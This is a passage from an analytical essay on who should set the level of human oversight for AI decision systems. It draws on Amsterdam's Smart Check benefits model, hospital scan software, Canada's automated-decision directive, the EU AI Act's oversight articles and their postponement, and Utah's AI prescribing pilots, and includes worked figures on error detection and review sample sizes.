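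The city went ahead. An early version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others, so the developers changed how much weight the training data gave to different groups. In a 2023 pilot with almost 1,600 real applications, the program wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often instead. According to the city's overview, the program seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The journalists, who obtained versions of the model and data from the city, report that the program flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

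Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023. The Participation Council had changed the program's variables but did not have the power to decide whether the program should exist, which was the question its members cared about most. They and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with rising living costs and the paperwork that claimants face.

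### Three ways of dividing the choice

Each of the five candidates has a serious weakness, so it seems better to divide the decision among them than to give it to one. The largest share could go to those who bear the risk, those who have the knowledge or those who can be held to account.

| System | Who bears the risk | Who has the knowledge | Who can be held to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist's assistant | Mostly the novelist | The novelist about her prose, the provider about the model | The novelist, to her publisher and readers |
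| Hospital's scan software | Patients | Radiologists and the provider | The hospital and the doctor who signs the report |
| Benefits software | Mostly claimants, but also taxpayers | Assessors, the supplier, and claimants about their own lives | The office's director and the politicians above her |

Under all three principles, the novelist should mainly set the level of oversight herself. The provider should tell her what it knows about the assistant's mistakes, and she can then supervise the assistant as much or as little as she likes. If she writes a biography instead and the assistant invents a quotation, the person misquoted bears part of the risk, so the publisher would have good reason to insist that somebody check every quotation. The right level of oversight therefore depends on what she is writing as well as on the tool.

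In the hospital, the principles conflict. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding. On a cautious setting, the software misses 2 bleeds and raises 150 false alarms. On a less cautious one, it misses 6 and raises 40. Radiologists and the provider can establish these figures, but their expertise doesn't settle whether catching four more bleeds is worth 110 more false alarms, each of which takes a doctor away from someone else. Patients bear the consequences of both missed bleeds and false alarms, so they have a claim to decide. But a patient with a suspected bleed may be unconscious, so patients' representatives would have to help choose the setting beforehand.

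Accountability could push a hospital that fears lawsuits to choose the cautious setting and require a signature on every scan, even if this does more harm overall. A family may sue over a missed bleed, while a patient who waited two hours longer because of false alarms may never learn why. Requiring a signature could also turn the doctor into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It would be fairer to hold people accountable for choices they actually made than to let whoever will be blamed make the choice.

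The conflict is sharpest in the benefits office. In Amsterdam, Smart Check's project manager wanted about twelve more months to test and improve it, while the Participation Council had wanted it stopped before the pilot began. Groot Wassink, who was politically accountable for it, said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. That accountability led to Smart Check being stopped, as the council wanted, but the city went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Politicians may find bias in an existing practice easier to justify than bias in a new system.

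The principles conflict less if each governs a different part of the choice. In the benefits office, the assessors and the supplier could report what errors each arrangement would produce and what it would cost. Claimants could say which errors matter most to them and propose arrangements that nobody else had considered. Elected politicians could then choose, publish their reasons and answer for the result. The law would guarantee minimum protections that none of them could bargain away, including the claimant's right to appeal.

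Some conflicts would remain. If claimants wanted a phone call before every refusal, the politicians might agree to pay for only half the calls and say that taxpayers elected them to set budgets. The claimants could reply that they can't take their claims to another office, which on Maas's view makes their lack of control more serious. That seems a good reason to give claimants more than an advisory role when a decision could make them lose their homes. For example, they could have the power to suspend automatic refusals until an independent auditor had examined the errors. The novelist doesn't need such power over her provider, as long as she can take her manuscript and leave.

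## How Canada, the European Union and Utah set the level

Canada, the European Union and the US state of Utah each set the level of oversight differently. Canadian federal departments score a system with a questionnaire, and the score determines how much oversight it needs. The EU applies the same duties to whole categories of systems and splits those duties between provider and deployer. Utah lets a company start under close supervision, then loosens it as more patients use the system.

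### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds roughly 97 federal institutions. It applies to systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, even if an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of software that recommends approving or denying benefit applications. The directive would therefore cover the benefits office's software if the office were a Canadian federal department. It doesn't cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age, or systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly since. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt, although it pays the country's main child benefit.

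A department completes the questionnaire when it begins to design a system and again before putting it into use, and publishes the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
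| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Data can add slightly more points than impact, so a system that uses sensitive records for a fairly harmless purpose could score as high as one that uses ordinary records but can lead to people losing their homes.

The score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attached these requirements to them:

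| Level | Final decision | Explanation | Approval of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact (0–25%) | The system may decide alone | A published explanation of common results | None |
| II, moderate (26–50%) | The system may decide alone | Also an explanation to the person with every refusal | None |
| III, high (51–75%) | A person must decide | As for Level II | The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant |
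| IV, very high (76–100%) | A person must decide | As for Level II | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government has since changed the directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a November draft, still let Level I and II systems make decisions on their own. But staff would check the quality of the systems' work and could override them, and an assistant deputy minister would have to approve each system. At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the output for accuracy and appropriateness and make the final decision. Departments would also record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults.

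The Government of Canada adopted amendments on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* summarises them as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The adopted text differs from the draft, so a department can't rely on the draft's exact wording. The extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

### How a system drops a level

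Suppose the benefits software scores 90 points for risk. That is 53 per cent of 169, which puts it at Level III, so a person must make every final decision. The department then answers 41 questions about its safeguards, worth up to 77 points. If it gets at least 80 per cent of those points, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45 per cent of 169

The software is now at Level II. Under both the 2024 text and the draft, it could refuse claims without a caseworker, and the claimant would get an explanation with her refusal. The deputy head would no longer have to approve the software under the 2024 text, but under the draft an assistant deputy minister would have to approve it and staff would be able to override it.

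There is a case for some deduction, because good safeguards make a system less risky, but a family that loses its flat suffers just as much at Level II as at Level III. The cut-off is also abrupt. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department that raises its safeguards score from 61 to 62 may drop its caseworkers' final say. Consulting people is worth only 10 of the 77 points. A department could score 62 from the other 67 and let the software refuse claims without ever having asked a claimant about it.

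The scoring has two further weaknesses. Departments score their own systems, and a lower level means less work for them. A manager who wants to launch a system quickly therefore has a reason to describe its effects as moderate. Outsiders can challenge a published score, but according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, review by outside experts is compulsory only from Level II upwards. A department that wrongly places a system at Level I therefore avoids review by the experts most likely to notice the mistake.

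The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each questionnaire and sign a summary of how the system complies. This would make a named official answerable for the score, though the official would still work for the department that wanted the system. The official may also have lacked a clear standard to judge it by. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian parliamentarians that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet but nobody had developed one, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

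The other weakness is that departments must choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. This rule is sensible for safeguards, because a department shouldn't get credit for protection it can't confirm. But for risks, it lets a department get a lower score by not knowing the answer. If the department in the example didn't know the answers that accounted for 6 of its 90 points, it would score 84, or just under 50 per cent, and the software would be at Level II without any deduction. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be fairer to the people affected and would give the department a reason to find out.

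### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk or not, without using points, and Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system. The benefits software would be high-risk because the Act lists systems that assess whether people are entitled to public benefits as high-risk. The hospital's scan software would usually be high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body has to check.

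Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's independence and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
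- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but they don't include approving every decision. Article 14 comes closest to requiring such approval for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Article 14 would allow a caseworker to supervise benefits software on the loop, though the GDPR's separate limits on automated decisions would still apply.

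The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of the benefits software could design it to show each doubtful deposit next to an override button. The provider could also state in the instructions that caseworkers must check any transfer from a private person before refusing a claim.

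Article 26 requires the office, as deployer, to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also tell claimants that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

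This division is sensible, since a supplier can't train the office's staff and the office can't redesign the screen. But Article 26 leaves the office free to organise its own resources, and neither article sets how much time a caseworker should have for each file. The claimant could argue that two minutes is not the "necessary support". The office could reply that it trained the caseworker and gave him an override button. If the supplier's instructions require him to check every private transfer and the office gives him no time to do so, the supplier and the office can blame each other or the caseworker.

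The Act also doesn't say how many errors an overseer must catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. An office can test that, and the overseer in the earlier calculation would pass if the software erred 10 per cent of the time but fail if it erred 5 per cent. But this definition comes from guidance, not Article 14, so an office could fail the test and still argue that it complied with the Act.

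As in Canada, much of the assessing is done by organisations that have an interest in the result. Providers of most listed systems check for themselves whether their systems meet the requirements. They also decide whether the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks applies, though they must document their reasons and register the system. The benefits software probably wouldn't qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and judging someone's finances from her bank records is a form of profiling.

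### The dispute over the delay

These duties were due to apply to the benefits software from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as public benefits and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
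| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in service | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. Technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems were both late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. Suppliers would have had to show that people could oversee their software effectively before any European standard set out what counted as effective oversight, and some might have spent money on measures they later had to replace.

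Critics can answer that the delay will hurt people affected by these systems, who did nothing to cause it. A standard that arrives in 2028 won't help a claimant whom the software wrongly refuses in 2027. The exemption for systems already in service also gives private companies a reason to rush products into use before the new date. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), another law firm's briefing, attributes the changes partly to sustained pressure from industry.

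The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, 2026). The vote is a poor measure of support for the delay, because the amendments also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

Missing standards are a much better reason to delay the duties of providers than those of deployers. A supplier may need a standard to know how to test its interface, but the benefits office doesn't need one to train its caseworkers, give them authority to overrule the software or allow them more than two minutes a file. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed the technical ones. The office would still have had to wait for some of the supplier's instructions, but it could have started with what it already knew.

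According to the preamble, the changes should not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks. This may be true of the rules that eventually apply. Until then, people have less legal protection than the original timetable provided for, and how much they lose in practice depends on how well organisations would have complied in 2026.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of review:

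1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. A physician reviews the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, she can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has started using the cream. In the third, most patients' prescriptions go out without any physician seeing them.

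The legal basis is a contract between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's professional licensing division and Nolla. Under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules for Nolla for twelve months, and only for the services in the company's proposal. Nolla can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. The agreement also includes a statement that Utah doesn't endorse the technology.

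Utah had already tried this approach with renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, partly because patients struggle with costs and a shortage of doctors. That pilot's design has physicians review more cases than the acne pilot does, with 250 patients reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Acne creams are generally less dangerous than drugs for diabetes or depression, so the comparison doesn't show that the acne pilot is too lax. But a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, while Nolla's system has to decide what the patient needs.

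Doctors objected to how the state set up the earlier pilot. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the state had no financial interest in any company and that each agreement was "a controlled test" of safety and governance. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that comparisons of the system's decisions with those of supervising clinicians had so far revealed incidents rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings are somewhat reassuring, but without the number of cases and incidents they don't show how often the system was wrong.

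### What evidence should permit each step

The number of patients shows how much review has taken place, but the next step should depend on what the reviewers found. Even a perfect record may provide little evidence about rare errors. The table shows the probability that physicians would see no serious error, assuming they recognise every one that occurs.

| True rate of serious errors | None among 100 patients | None among 500 patients |
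|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

So a system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have a more than one in three chance of passing the first stage without a visible mistake. The harm would almost certainly show up within the first 500 patients, but the last 400 of them would have received their prescriptions before a physician reviewed them.

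Before the first stage, it would be sensible for Nolla to test the system on many more than 100 cases. These could include past consultations and invented patients with known risks, such as a pregnant woman who should not use certain acne drugs. During the first stage, some physicians should choose a treatment before they see the system's choice. If they see it first, a high approval rate may show only that they tend to agree with the system, as users of Anthropic's programming agent did.

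The second step, from reviewing everyone to reviewing a sample, needs evidence about patients as well as prescriptions. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work. If 50 people a week signed up, the pilot would reach its 500th patient after ten weeks, when few patients would know whether their treatment had helped. The state should wait for those results and compare them with results from similar patients treated by doctors.

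It should also look at patient groups separately. If 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see, finding no errors among those 10 is still compatible with an error rate of about 26 per cent for that group.

The weekly sample has to be large enough for physicians to notice if the system gets worse. If they check 20 random prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 5 per cent, they would have a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance would be 18 per cent. They would learn more if, in addition to the random sample, they checked the cases most likely to go wrong, such as patients who report pregnancy or come back with a rash.

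Finally, certain evidence should send the system back a stage. One serious error that the system could easily repeat might be enough, and a new version of the model should have to qualify again for less oversight. Someone other than the company should decide, because reviews cost money. Three minutes of a physician's time would cost $7.50 at $150 an hour, while subscriptions start at $4.99 a month.

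### Who decides and who can reverse the choice

| | Who sets the level | On what evidence | Who can reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The Treasury Board sets the rules; the department scores its system | Answers to a questionnaire, with outside review from Level II | The department, through a new assessment; the Treasury Board can act if a department breaks the rules |
| EU | Lawmakers choose the categories; providers and deployers choose the measures | The provider's assessment and tests, then monitoring in use | The deployer can stop using the system; authorities can restrict or withdraw it |
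| Utah | The AI policy office, the licensing division and the company agree | Physicians' reviews of real prescriptions | All parties together can amend the safety protocol; the agreement ends after twelve months unless extended |

Canada gathers most of its evidence before a system affects anyone, which protects the first people to encounter it. But its questionnaire mainly measures how much harm a system could do, and doesn't show a department how many mistakes its own caseworkers would catch. Utah's reviews could provide that figure, but they rely partly on what happens to real patients. The EU requires work both before and after a system is in use, but leaves each organisation to decide how much evidence of effective oversight is enough.

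Reversing a choice is hardest in Utah when the company has kept its promises but they turn out to be too weak. The state can propose a stricter safety protocol, but an amendment needs Nolla's signature. If the company breaks the terms, the state could remove it from the programme immediately under the version of the law given in FindLaw's *Utah Code § 13-72-302* (2025). In Canada, a department can restore a person's final say whenever it likes, but the same department may have wanted to remove it. EU authorities can act against a supplier's or deployer's wishes if they have enough staff to discover the problem.

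The people affected have little say over the level in any of these arrangements. An acne patient who distrusts the AI can at least see a doctor, if she can afford one. The claimant has no other office to go to, so introducing the AI in stages, as Utah does, would be riskier for her. The benefits office could instead run the first stage on old files. At the error rate in the invented test, careful assessors who checked 100 recommended refusals would find about 20 mistakes, and the software would be stopped before it could refuse her claim.
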